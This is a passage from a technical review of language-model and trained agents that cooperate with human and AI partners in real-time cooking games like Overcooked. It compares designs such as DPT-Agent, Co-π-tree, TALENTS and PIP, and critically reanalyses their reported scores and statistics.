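Designers can combine speed with careful reasoning by assigning them to different parts of the agent. An early example for cooking games was the Hierarchical Language Agent, which Liu, Yu and colleagues first described in 2023 and which combined a large language model with a smaller, faster one. The human player typed messages to the agent, which interpreted them using the conversation so far and turned them into skills. It therefore learned what its partner wanted largely from these messages, whereas agents in this field usually have to infer it from behaviour.

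Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that using a small language model for the fast part doesn't solve the problem, because small models still take time to reply and make poor choices. DPT-Agent uses a state machine instead. Its name refers to dual process theory, the idea in psychology that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking ("System 1") and a slow, deliberate one ("System 2"). The agent works as follows:

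1. The state machine always has a skill to carry out. By default it works on the order that will expire soonest, and a path-finding program turns each skill into moves.
2. From time to time, the language model reads the history of the game and its previous belief about the partner, and writes a new belief of under 100 words. The prompt asks which orders the partner does first, for example, and whether they prefer to prepare ingredients, assemble burgers or serve.
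3. A separate call reads the history and the latest belief and revises a short set of guidelines for the agent's own play, such as watching the beef more closely.
4. Another call reads the most recent events, the belief and the guidelines, and writes code that gives the state machine new tasks. A task can have a condition, such as preparing beef only if fewer than three pieces are cooked or cooking. If nothing needs to change, the model returns an empty list.

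The paper describes the last step as changing the state machine's logic. The prompts show more limited control. The code puts urgent tasks ahead of the machine's normal work, and each task runs once.

In one game, the partner was a program that only prepared beef. By step 78, about 20 seconds in, DPT-Agent had detected that its partner kept passing cooked beef to the counter, and had inferred that it should handle the lettuce and bread and assemble the burgers itself. This inference would remain useful for the rest of the game, so a ten-second delay in producing it would hardly matter.

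DPT-Agent is therefore better suited to recognising how a partner generally plays than to following each change of task. The reported latency covers only the call that writes the code. That code depends on a belief about the partner from an earlier call, so the belief is older than the reported latency.

### Results with scripted partners

Zhang, Wang and colleagues paired DPT-Agent with three scripted partners. One prepared only beef, one prepared only lettuce, and one assembled and served the burgers. They repeated the test with 17 language models and with two common ways of prompting them, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct has the model write down its reasoning before it acts, and Reflexion adds a review of past failures. Both agents also gave their instructions to a state machine as code. The table shows the average score across all 17 models and the results for five of them.

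| Language model | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without inference | DPT-Agent | DPT-Agent's reply time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 17 | 11.8 | 15.5 | 44.2 | 46.6 | 10.1 s |
| GPT-4o mini | −6.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 2.1 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 2.4 s |
| GPT-4o | 35.7 | 39.2 | 18.7 | 39.5 | 4.9 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 20.7 | 21.0 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 34.6 s |
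| o3-mini, high effort | −43.0 | −42.0 | 65.8 | 55.2 | 36.0 s |

DPT-Agent made even very slow models useful. With it, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score of any model, even though it took about 35 seconds, or nearly 140 game steps, to reply. With o3-mini at high effort, the ReAct and Reflexion agents typically contributed to no burgers, but DPT-Agent did well.

Most of this improvement came from parts of DPT-Agent other than its inference about the partner. Without the inference step, DPT-Agent scored 32 points more than ReAct on average. Adding inference raised the average by another 2.4 points, improving the score with ten of the 17 models and lowering it with the other seven. One model's row in the detailed results contains reply times instead of scores. For the remaining 16, the average gain from inference is 2.8 points with a standard error of about 2.3, so it could easily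 be due to chance.

This is surprising because the scripted partners should have been easy to understand. Each did the same job all game, so a correct description of one would have stayed correct. Perhaps the state machine already did most of what an agent would do with that description, since working through the most urgent order means supplying whatever the partner has not.

The large gain from the two-speed design is also hard to interpret, because all the agents in the table could use a state machine. One difference is that DPT-Agent's prompt told its language model to give new tasks only when a change was necessary, while ReAct's prompt told its model to give enough tasks to keep the agent busy. DPT-Agent may have done better partly because its language model interfered less.

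Results from the kitchen with a single cook support this explanation. The state machine scored 65.0 on its own. DPT-Agent without inference scored at most 60.0, with the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and around zero with several other models. The language model's advice therefore made play worse, or at best no better, in every case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't test the state machine alone with partners, so their results don't show how much the language model added in that setting. They acknowledge that DPT-Agent does not consistently outperform the state machine.

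### Results with people

DPT-Agent's human study is more informative about unseen partners, because people are less predictable than the scripts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recruited 71 university students and kept data from 68, 36 of whom played on one map and 32 on another. Each student played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, in random order and without being told which agent was which. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, a compromise between speed and ability. It took about two seconds to reply in the tests with scripted partners. The table gives the average scores and standard errors.

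| Agent | New Counter Circuit | New Asymmetric Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct with a state machine | 99.0 ± 9.9 | 115.0 ± 9.3 |
| Reflexion with a state machine | 97.8 ± 7.2 | 119.7 ± 10.5 |
| DPT-Agent without inference | 103.2 ± 7.1 | 152.0 ± 8.1 |
| DPT-Agent | 111.5 ± 5.4 | 160.6 ± 8.0 |

DPT-Agent without inference outscored the better of the two older designs by 32 points in New Asymmetric Advantages and by four in New Counter Circuit. The two-speed design therefore made a clear difference in only one of the kitchens.

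The paper says that inferring the human's behaviour brought a significant further improvement. The gains were 8.3 and 8.6 points, less than half the value of a beef burger. If the averages for the two versions were independent, the standard error of the difference on the first map would be

√(7.1² + 5.4²) ≈ 8.9

On the second map it would be about 11.4. Averaged over both maps, the gain is 8.5 points with a standard error of about 7.2. Researchers usually look for a difference of at least two standard errors, and this one is only slightly more than one. The same people played with both versions, so comparing each person's scores between versions might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The gain was positive on both maps, which is mildly encouraging.

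On the first map, participants ranked the full DPT-Agent first, both for cooperation and as their preferred partner. On the second map, they preferred the version that made no inferences about them, even though they scored slightly lower with it. That version did a somewhat larger share of the work, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that people like partners who do more.

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier human study by many of the same researchers, used a language-model agent in a real-time cooking game. It varied whether the agent reasoned about its partner and whether the two could exchange messages. Here too, the agent's theory of mind had no significant effect on team performance, but it helped people understand the agent and feel that the agent understood them. Teams did worse when messages could go both ways, and most participants thought that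 talking added to their workload. Explicit communication evidently burdens players in a fast game, so telling the agent what to do, as in the Hierarchical Language Agent, is not always an easy substitute for having it infer their intent.

### Other ways to divide the work

In DPT-Agent, the fast part can't use a thought from the slow part until that thought is finished. Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker removes this wait by running two language models side by side. One reasons at length about a plan. Towards the end of each step, the other reads the latest game state and the unfinished reasoning, then chooses an action before time runs out.

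AgileThinker played Overcooked with a scripted partner that brings onions either to a pot or to a counter. On a scale where 1 is the highest score observed, AgileThinker scored 0.89. The fast model alone scored 0.57, and the slow model alone scored 0.00 because its plans were always out of date. The fast model needed about 2,000 tokens per step to reach its best score.

These scores come from a real-time test in which each step lasted six minutes, 1,440 times as long as in DPT-Agent's kitchen. At that pace, a 100-step game would take ten hours. The experiment shows that a faster model can benefit from unfinished reasoning, but leaves open whether such an agent could keep up with a person.

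Liu, Zhang and Huang aimed for a pace that people would find natural. Their agent, MonTA, normally follows a simple plan of its own. A monitor checks about seven times a second whether the two cooks are about to get in each other's way, and calls GPT-4o only if they are. GPT-4o then either chooses a different task or route for the agent, or writes an instruction for the human.

To choose the parts, the researchers tested several models on scenes from Overcooked and measured how often they could detect a conflict, reassign the tasks and find a new route. Each cell gives the success rate and the reply time.

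| Model | Detects a conflict | Reassigns tasks | Finds a new route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80% / 0.42 s | 68% / 2.09 s | 43% / 0.79 s |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% / 0.14 s | 19% / 2.11 s | 24% / 0.48 s |
| Llama 3B | 53% / 0.08 s | 0% / 2.62 s | 10% / 0.26 s |
| Llama 1B | 55% / 0.04 s | 0% / 2.84 s | 3% / 0.15 s |
| Comparison with stored scenes | 92% / 0.15 s | – | – |

Smaller models were faster at detecting conflicts and finding routes, but at reassigning tasks they were slower and almost always wrong. The best monitor converts the description of the scene into a list of numbers and checks whether it is more similar to stored scenes that called for a change of plan or to scenes that did not. This method does not use a chatbot, and it was more accurate than GPT-4o and almost three times as fast.

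MonTA's advantage was largest in narrow kitchens. In two of them, it averaged 53 and 77 points when paired with a "greedy" agent, which follows its own plan and never gives way. Two greedy agents playing together scored nothing in either kitchen because they blocked each other.

However, avoiding a collision is easier than inferring intent. In the scenes used to test the models, the prompt stated where the other cook was heading. The study's 32 volunteers didn't play with MonTA but rated its instructions in 20 scenes, finding them reasonable and consistent in nearly 75% of the scenes. A good instruction could still arrive too late in a live game, since GPT-4o took about two seconds to reassign a task.

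The fast part of an agent can also be a trained neural network. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to follow short English instructions, which the controllers did correctly 92.8% of the time. To create training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o describe stretches of a controller's own play as instructions. During a game, the planner, a vision-language model that can read both images and text, prepares the next instruction while the controller carries out the current one. When the controller signals that it has finished, the planner has to produce only a few more words.

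This arrangement uses the waiting time well. In all seven environments tested, including Overcooked, it did better than having GPT-4o choose every movement. But each new game needs its own trained controller, and in the cooperative tasks the planners could send each other messages, so an agent didn't have to work out a silent partner's intent.

### Training a model to think against the clock

All these designs work around a language model that learned to reason without time limits. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of Frogger and Snake that keep moving while the model thinks. The most demanding version advanced one step for every 50 tokens the model generated. At that setting, a model would have to generate 200 tokens a second to keep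 up with a game that advances every quarter of a second.

Schneider and colleagues address the "stale state problem", in which an agent reasons from outdated information. An agent ordinarily receives a new observation only after it acts, so a long chain of reasoning relies on the old one. They insert each new observation into the model's text while it reasons, so it can revise its decision before it acts. They also start training with plenty of time per step and gradually reduce it.

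In Snake, with 200 tokens per step, a model trained in paused games earned 0.16 of the available reward on familiar tasks. Training in real time raised this to 0.56, and inserting new observations raised it to 0.94. With only 100 tokens per step, inserting observations raised the reward only from 0.54 to 0.57, but adding the gradual schedule raised it to 0.90.

AgileThinker did much worse under these conditions. When built from the model trained in paused games, it earned only 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks, averaged over all speeds. Its success in Wen and colleagues' tests therefore seems to depend on long steps or stronger models.

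The same technique could in principle help the cook who set off for a dish while the partner was fetching the onion. A new observation would show the partner turning towards the dishes, and the model could take it into account without restarting its reasoning. However, neither Frogger nor Snake has a partner, so it is unclear whether a model could learn to revise a belief about someone's intent as readily as it learned to avoid a car. The agent would also need training in real-time games, whereas ProAgent and DPT-Agent can use an existing language model without further training.

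## Moving the reasoning to before the game

A designer can also avoid the delay by having the language model do all its reasoning before the game. The model writes a set of rules, and an ordinary program follows them during play without querying the model again. Zhang, Liang and colleagues built their decision-tree agent, Co-π-tree, this way.

Similar systems exist outside cooking games. In *RL-LLM-DT* (2024), a language model turned a decision tree for a curling game into Python code, and the researchers tested the code by training a neural network to play against it. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes code for humanoid robots. The model can't respond as often as a robot needs commands, but the code can run at that speed.

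### How Co-π-tree writes and revises its rules

Co-π-tree has two decision trees, which are sets of nested if-then rules. The first predicts the partner's current skill from the fixed-format record of the scene (held objects, pots and recent skills). The second uses the same record and the prediction to choose the agent's own skill. For example, if the partner is holding an onion, the first tree normally predicts that they will put it in a pot.

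To learn the trees, the agent practises with one "source partner", such as an agent trained by self-play. Each round works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the rules of the game, the available skills and a few example scenes, and writes the prediction tree in words. A second query adds the action tree.
2. Another query converts both trees into a Python function. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and fixes it.
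3. The function plays with the source partner. A hand-written program called the executor turns each skill into moves. It also records each scene, whether the chosen skill was possible and whether the prediction was correct.
4. If the team scores at least as well as it did with the best earlier version, the agent keeps the new version. Otherwise it goes back to the earlier one.
5. A final query reads the record of the best version, picks the one branch that seems to waste the most time, and describes how to change it.

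The next round starts from this advice, along with the best version so far and short summaries of the versions the agent has kept. Zhang, Liang and colleagues ran ten rounds.

The final score alone doesn't show which decision lost the team a soup, so it helps to change only one branch at a time. But the model writes out the trees again every round, and only its instructions keep it from changing other branches too.

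The search can also get stuck. To encourage more varied ideas, the agent raises the temperature of the queries that write the trees and code:

temperature = min(1.2, 0.4 × (1 + ln(1 + u)))

Here u is the number of rounds since the last improvement. The temperature starts at 0.4, rises to about 0.68 after one unsuccessful round and reaches its limit of 1.2 after seven.

During play, the function runs at every time step. This gives Co-π-tree an advantage over ProAgent, which normally finishes a skill before choosing again. If the partner picks up a dish, Co-π-tree can abandon its own trip to the dishes on the next step. But the record contains no positions, so the agent can't react when the partner merely turns towards the dishes.

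### Repairing a branch that fetched dishes too early

The paper gives an example from Cramped Room, with a behaviour-cloned agent as the source partner. The first version of the tree averaged 160.0 points. When the agent's hands were empty and a soup was ready, it went for a dish even if a pot still needed onions. The agent made three repairs that survived into the final version:

- With empty hands, it now fetches a dish only if a soup is ready and no pot needs onions. If a pot does need onions, it fetches one.
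- If it is holding a dish and no soup is ready, it puts the dish down while a pot is cooking. If all the pots are idle, it picks up an onion.
- If a soup is ready and no pot needs onions, it now expects an empty-handed partner to fetch a dish. Before, its default prediction was always an onion.

The best version averaged 186.7 points, an improvement of about 1.3 soups per game.

The first repair probably did not cause this improvement. Cramped Room has only one pot, which can't contain a finished soup and need onions at the same time, so the repair should make no difference there. The second repair contains a mistake, because a cook holding a dish can't pick up an onion. The prompt for choosing repairs gives this as an example of a change to avoid.

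The third repair is a more plausible cause. In the final tree, if the agent last predicted that the partner would handle the dish, the agent fetches an onion for the next soup instead. Some of the improvement could also be luck. The two averages could come from as few as three games each, with totals of 24 and 28 soups, and picking the best of several versions favours those that happened to have good games.

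### Scores with unseen AI partners

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested Co-π-tree with agents trained by SP, PBT, FCP, MEP, COLE and BC. They used each of the six in turn as the source partner and tested the resulting tree with the other five, so the agent never practised with its test partners. The two online agents, ProAgent and CausalPlan, played with all six.

The table gives the mean rewards as Player 0 and Player 1. The last row averages all ten values in each column.

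| Layout | Co-π-tree | ProAgent | CausalPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 182.3 / 180.1 | 171.0 / 168.3 | 174.5 / 170.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 165.9 / 162.1 | 151.0 / 143.3 | 155.7 / 152.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 117.8 / 116.0 | 108.3 / 106.0 | 108.8 / 104.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 274.6 / 239.1 | 256.7 / 228.3 | 250.4 / 228.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 62.7 / 35.6 | 56.7 / 33.3 | 64.3 / 34.5 |
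| Average | 153.6 | 142.3 | 144.4 |

The paper's headline result is a 35.4% improvement in reward, but this compares Co-π-tree with the average of all eight baselines, which is 113.5. That average includes weak agents such as BC (83.5) and SP (99.3). The improvement over the online agents is much smaller:

- Over ProAgent: 153.6 / 142.3 = 1.08, or about 8%.
- Over CausalPlan: 153.6 / 144.4 = 1.06, or about 6%.

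Both differences are roughly half a soup per game. Each is smaller than the usual variation between games, but Co-π-tree beat ProAgent in all ten comparisons and CausalPlan in nine, so the advantage is probably real. However, Co-π-tree used GPT-4o, and if ProAgent ran on its original GPT-3.5, the newer model could account for some of the difference.

These scores also can't be compared with those from other papers. In the original study by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, ProAgent averaged 154.4 over the same ten combinations, slightly more than Co-π-tree here, but it played with a different set of partners.

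Co-π-tree scored highest in eight of the ten rows. Both exceptions were in Forced Coordination, where CausalPlan was slightly ahead as Player 0 and PBT was far ahead as Player 1.

The first version of the trees, before any practice or repairs, averaged 142.1 points, almost exactly the same as ProAgent, and takes only about three queries to write. In these kitchens, then, most of what ProAgent gains from querying a language model throughout the game could be written down in advance. Co-π-tree's lead comes from the repairs.

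### Spreading the cost over many games

Co-π-tree used 77.7% fewer queries than the mean of the two online agents, counting the queries needed to write and repair its trees. Its decisions during play took 97.1% less time, not counting the time spent writing the trees. The small remaining delay can't come from the language model, so it presumably comes from path-finding and other ordinary computation.

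The saving in queries depends on how many games the agent plays. An online agent pays for its reasoning again in every game, while Co-π-tree pays once. If the tree takes C queries to write and an online agent uses q queries per game, the saving over n games is

saving = 1 − C / (n × q)

The paper counts queries for one complete run of each method. If a run is one game for an online agent, C/q is 0.223, and the tree saves 77.7% of queries over one game, 97.8% over ten and 99.8% over a hundred. The online agents would use fewer queries than the tree only in an unusually short game, one of less than about 89 steps (0.223 × 400).

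These figures are plausible. Ten rounds of four queries make 40, not counting any fixes to the code, so the online agents would need about 180 queries per game.

*Agentic Compilation* (2026) makes the same calculation for programs that carry out tasks on websites. An agent that queries a model at every step costs twice as much if it does the task twice as often, whereas a program the model has already written needs no further queries. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to write rules for assessing company founders. Applying the rules to 100,000 founders takes no more queries than applying them to 1,000, and a rule always gives the same result for the same founder.

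Reasoning before the game saves many queries only if the same rules remain useful across games. With a separate tree for each position in the five kitchens, Co-π-tree would need about 400 queries. Over hundreds of games, that is still only a few queries per game, but an agent that plays one game in each of many new kitchens would save much less.

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) studied advance reasoning by giving language models the background to a maths problem before the question, so that they could work out useful facts beforehand. With ten questions about the same background, the average cost per question fell by up to a factor of 2.5, assuming that text generated while a user is waiting costs ten times as much as text generated in advance. The benefit was greatest when the question was easy to predict from the background. Overcooked suits this approach because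 a cook has only six skills to choose from, but an unusual partner can still create situations that the rules don't cover well.

Programs written in advance can score higher on average than much stronger models that reason during play. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) had the small Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete programs for 16 one-player text games, revising each about 89 times on average. The programs had an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, although GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the tests with GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

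Lou and colleagues didn't write complete programs for two-player games, which they consider much harder because good play requires reasoning about the other player's strategy. Co-π-tree makes this problem easier by choosing only among a few skills and leaving the movements to the executor.

### When acting on a prediction helps

Zhang, Liang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the agent. In one, GPT-4o used the prediction tree only while writing the action tree. Another had no prediction tree, and a third used the full method without repairs. The table averages results across the two positions in each layout.

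| Layout | Full method | Prediction only while writing | No prediction | No repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 181.2 | 176.4 | 166.9 | 162.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 164.0 | 168.7 | 155.0 | 151.1 |
| Counter Circuit | 116.9 | 112.4 | 105.6 | 102.4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 256.9 | 262.4 | 250.7 | 243.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 49.2 | 55.1 | 47.4 | 51.3 |
| Average | 153.6 | 155.0 | 145.1 | 142.1 |

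Considering the partner while writing the rules raised the average by about ten points. Acting explicitly on the prediction during play then lowered it by 1.3 points and worsened results in six of the ten combinations of layout and position. The differences are again smaller than the variation between games, but there is no sign of an overall benefit with AI partners.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that trained agents are sometimes hard to interpret or predict. The prediction tree contains mostly common-sense rules, such as expecting a partner with an onion to put it in a pot, but a trained agent might hold on to the onion or leave it on a counter. When that happens, the full method acts on a wrong prediction, while the version that used predictions only for writing does not.

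Suppose that acting on a correct prediction saves five steps and acting on a wrong one wastes ten. If the prediction is correct with probability p, acting on it helps only when

5p > 10(1 − p)

so p has to be above two-thirds. Zhang, Liang and colleagues recorded whether each prediction was correct, but did not report how often this was the case.

The prediction may also add little information. It depends mainly on what the partner is holding and what they did last, and the action tree already has access to both. The repair process probably doesn't improve the predictions much either, because its instructions give prediction errors low priority unless the errors repeatedly waste time.

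The results were different with people. Twenty volunteers aged 18 to 30, nearly all new to Overcooked, played at least five practice rounds and then two games with each version, one in each position, with the versions in random order. The full method had the highest mean reward in all five layouts, followed by the version that used predictions only while writing and then the one without predictions. Statistical tests supported the full method's advantage in most comparisons.

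One possible reason is that people who have just learned the game tend to follow its obvious sequence of tasks, so common-sense predictions are more often correct. Another is that people adapt to the agent. If the agent expects a person to deliver the soup and leaves it for them, the person may notice and deliver it, which makes the prediction come true. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

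It also compared only versions of Co-π-tree, so it gives some evidence that acting on predictions helps with human partners, but not that people score higher with Co-π-tree than with a trained agent.

### Reading and editing the rules

One advantage of a decision tree is that people can read it and look for mistakes before anyone plays. In the final tree for Cramped Room, besides the impossible instruction to pick up an onion while holding a dish, they can find two conflicting rules. Both apply when a soup is ready, no pot needs onions, the agent's hands are empty and the partner has been carrying a dish for a few steps. One rule makes the agent fetch an onion, and a later one makes it fetch a second dish. If the code stops at the first rule that applies, the later one has no effect.

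A reader can also see that the agent wastes time while the soup cooks. When its hands are empty and the only pot is full, it picks up an onion, puts it on a counter and goes for another. Fetching a dish would often be better, but the prompt forbids this until a soup is ready. A designer could change that rule without retraining anything.

However, the tree does not always describe exactly what the agent does. The code-writing prompt suggests adding a function that replaces impossible actions with possible ones. Such a function could prevent the mistake with the onion, but the code would then behave differently from the tree that people read.

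Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested whether readable rules help the people who play with an agent. They divided 50 participants into five groups, who each played four games in two Overcooked kitchens. Some participants played with a decision-tree agent and could see its tree between games, while others played with the same agent but could not see the tree. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve the score.

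Participants who could edit the tree did better than those with a fixed one, but only in a kitchen where cooperation was optional. In a version of Forced Coordination, a neural network trained by FCP did significantly better than all the decision trees, including the edited ones. The trees in this study came from reinforcement learning and were weaker than the network from the start, so the result may not apply to trees written by a language model. It still suggests that readable rules are mainly useful to designers, or to players with the time and skill to change them.

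### What a fixed tree loses

Practising with a single partner can teach the agent habits that don't suit others. Zhang, Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Forced Coordination to this. For example, if the source partner always clears the shared counter quickly, a rule that puts out another onion whenever there is space will work well. With a slower partner, the same rule fills the counter with onions and leaves no room for the dish. The scores fit this explanation, since Forced Coordination was the only layout where the repairs did not help, though the differences there were small.

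Practising with several kinds of partner might reduce the problem. *PopGen* tested this with neural networks in Overcooked, keeping total training the same. Networks that had practised with only one or two kinds of partner scored about zero with at least one new partner in every run. With three or more kinds, the lowest score averaged up to 39 points. Co-π-tree could apply the same idea by keeping a repair only if it raised the average score across several source partners, but Zhang, Liang and colleagues did not test this.

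Co-π-tree also can't learn a partner's habits during the game. Its record contains only the partner's last completed skill and the agent's last prediction, so it can't represent that, for example, "this partner never delivers soup". DPT-Agent can revise its description of the partner and give itself new tasks as it plays. Two trees from separate runs might also develop incompatible habits, as Hayler and colleagues found with other code-writing agents, but Co-π-tree's tests didn't include such pairs.

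Another limitation is that somebody has to choose the skills, decide which facts go into the record and write the executor by hand. Forced Coordination needed extra fields for the counters and a separate list of skills for each side. A language model can't write a useful rule about facts missing from the record.

Finally, a fixed tree adapts less well to a new kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues learned a tree in one layout, with the behaviour-cloned agent as the source partner, and used it unchanged in the others. They measured how much of the usual score it kept:

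retention = (score with the tree from another layout) / (score with a tree learned in this layout) × 100%

When moved to a new layout, Co-π-tree kept most of its score in many cases, and sometimes matched or beat a tree learned there. It can transfer because its rules refer to objects and pots rather than positions, and the executor handles navigation. The tree transferred less well in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can do every task. A self-play agent transferred poorly even between layouts where its neural network could run.

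ProAgent had the highest retention because it reasons about the new kitchen as it plays, though it needs new queries in every game. Retention compares each agent with its own usual score, so an agent with higher retention doesn't necessarily score higher. In Cramped Room, for example, Co-π-tree normally averages 181.2 points and ProAgent 169.7, so Co-π-tree would match ProAgent's usual score by keeping about 94% of its own.

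## Comparison with agents trained to adapt to partners

ProAgent beat most of the trained agents of its time, but those agents had no explicit way to infer what kind of partner they had. Some newer trained agents do this by representing the partner with numbers instead of sentences, and they can update their estimate at every step. They therefore compete with language-model agents at adapting to a partner as well as at speed.

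### Learning a space of strategies

One such agent is TALENTS, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, prepare for a kitchen in four stages:

1. They train a population of agents in the kitchen and record 500 to 700 games between them, each 2,400 steps long.
2. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress 50 steps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers. It has to predict the player's next 50 actions from these numbers and the current scene, so the numbers come to represent the player's strategy.
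3. A clustering program sorts similar strategies into groups. In one kitchen, it found 11.
4. They train the agent's own policy. In each practice game, the autoencoder generates the actions of a partner from one group, and the policy receives the group's label. It learns to favour different skills with different groups.

This resembles PLASTIC–Policy, which also prepares a response to each type of partner, but here nobody has to define the types.

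GAMMA, an earlier method, uses the same kind of autoencoder to generate practice partners, but it doesn't sort them into groups or estimate during a game which group the current partner belongs to. Comparing the two agents therefore gives some idea of how much the sorting and estimation help.

### Finding the current partner's strategy

At the start of a game, TALENTS gives all K groups the same weight. After each action by the partner, it multiplies the weight w of each group by a measure of how well that group predicted the action:

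w′ = w × P(action | group)^η

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and moves them part of the way back towards equality:

w ← (1 − α) × w′ + α / K

The agent plays the response it learned for the group with the highest weight. The first step is Bayes' rule with less weight on the evidence, because Li and colleagues set η to 0.2. The second step, called "fixed share", is a version of the remedy mentioned earlier for partners who change type, with α set to 0.4.

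Suppose there are two groups, and the partner takes 100 actions that each have a probability of 0.7 under group A and 0.1 under group B. The partner then switches to actions that each have a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B. With fixed share, group B has the larger weight after two of these actions, whereas without it the two weights would not be equal again until the partner had taken 100.

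The same setting makes earlier evidence lose its influence quickly. If the next five actions fit both groups equally well, only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the leading group's advantage remains. TALENTS is therefore better suited to tracking a partner's current behaviour than to learning their habits over time.

Li and colleagues tested fixed share by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version of the agent without it failed to adjust to the new partner and earned less in the second half. They also conclude from a mathematical guarantee that, with an entirely new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar known strategy. This conclusion is too strong, because the guarantee limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, not lost points, and two partners who move in similar ways can still need different help.

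### How well TALENTS plays

Li and colleagues used a version of the Burrito game with time limits on orders. The 12 unseen test partners had different preferences, such as washing plates or avoiding it. The table shows the agents' average scores after practising with a separate population of similar partners. The last column shows the scores of an ordinary agent trained to play well with that whole population.

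| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Ordinary trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS beat GAMMA in all four kitchens, though not by much in Forced Coordination. The ordinary agent was almost as good as TALENTS in Ring and better in Forced Coordination. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the generated practice partners are unhelpful. In a kitchen where neither cook can score alone, an agent learns little from playing with them.

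The number of groups that partners are divided into also matters. In Open, TALENTS scored 866 with 11 groups, 620 with four, and 651 with a single group, which leaves nothing to infer about the partner. Using more groups therefore doesn't reliably help.

In a study, 119 people played a four-minute game with each of the three agents. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either alternative. Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the ordinary agent for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. The researchers slowed all the agents down because people take only three or four actions per second in a game that allows ten.

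### Partners who are out of view

TALENTS observes every action its partner takes, which isn't possible if the partner is often out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an agent called PIP. In the paper's version of Burrito, each cook sees only a seven-by-seven square around itself.

A limited view first causes a problem when the autoencoder learns strategies. Two partners may look alike to one cook because it cannot see the actions that distinguish them. Yang and colleagues therefore train a "teacher" autoencoder on everything that either cook can see, then train a "student" with only one cook's view to represent strategies in the same way. The student generates PIP's practice partners.

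During a game, PIP also has to keep track of a partner it can't see. A separate part of its network remembers past observations and estimates three things:

- The partner's location, as a probability for each two-by-two block of the kitchen, both now and up to 20 steps ahead.
- The partner's likely actions over the next nine steps.
- The partner's general tendencies, meaning the mix of actions it will take after that.

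The policy receives these estimates, along with a measure of how uncertain the location is. During training, the simulator provides the partner's true positions and actions as targets. To discourage overconfidence, the location target also gives some probability to every block the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it. Although PIP stands for "Predicting Intention of Partner", it predicts only the partner's positions and actions, not its task.

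With 12 unseen partners, PIP scored 249 in Open, 126 in Ring and 78 in Hallway. The next best agent, GOAT, scored 166, 77 and 62. GOAT is a variant of GAMMA that looks for practice partners the agent does badly with. In Forced Coordination, PIP was effectively tied with the best alternative. The test was demanding because PIP's practice partners came from a population trained with MEP, while the test partners were trained with a different method.

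In Open, adding only the new autoencoder to GAMMA raised its score from 163 to 182, adding only the estimates about the partner raised it to 183, and adding both raised it to 249. When the researchers blocked the estimates from reaching the policy, scores fell most with the partners who were most often out of view, which is good evidence that the estimates help with hidden partners.

However, they can't fully explain PIP's lead. Yang and colleagues also trained and tested agents that could see the entire kitchen, while their partners still had a limited view. PIP scored 256, hardly more than before, and its lead over GAMMA grew from 86 points to 113. Predicting the partner's actions may be useful even when the partner is visible.

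Sixty-six people then played with each of three agents for two minutes, also with a limited view. They averaged 476 points with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA, and 48 of them ranked PIP first. PIP takes only about two milliseconds to compute a batch of 64 decisions. Yang and colleagues did not compare PIP with TALENTS or with a language-model agent.

### Trained and language-model agents with the same partners

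Goel and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They tested TALENTS and GAMMA with the same 12 partners as BayesBeliefAgent, which interrupts its skill when the partner's actions contradict its belief. All the agents chose from a list of 27 skills. The table shows mean rewards, with GPT-4o as BayesBeliefAgent's language model.

| Layout and partners | TALENTS | GAMMA | BayesBeliefAgent |
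| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, logistics | 1212 | 1189 | 1533 |
| Open, cooking | 398 | 360 | 337 |
| Open, sourcing | 1101 | 692 | 1420 |
| Ring, logistics | 1019 | 1124 | 663 |
| Ring, cooking | 935 | 649 | 231 |
| Ring, sourcing | 1237 | 864 | 506 |
| Forced Coordination, logistics | 53 | 46 | 14 |
| Forced Coordination, cooking | 34 | 64 | 9 |
| Forced Coordination, sourcing | 38 | 54 | 18 |

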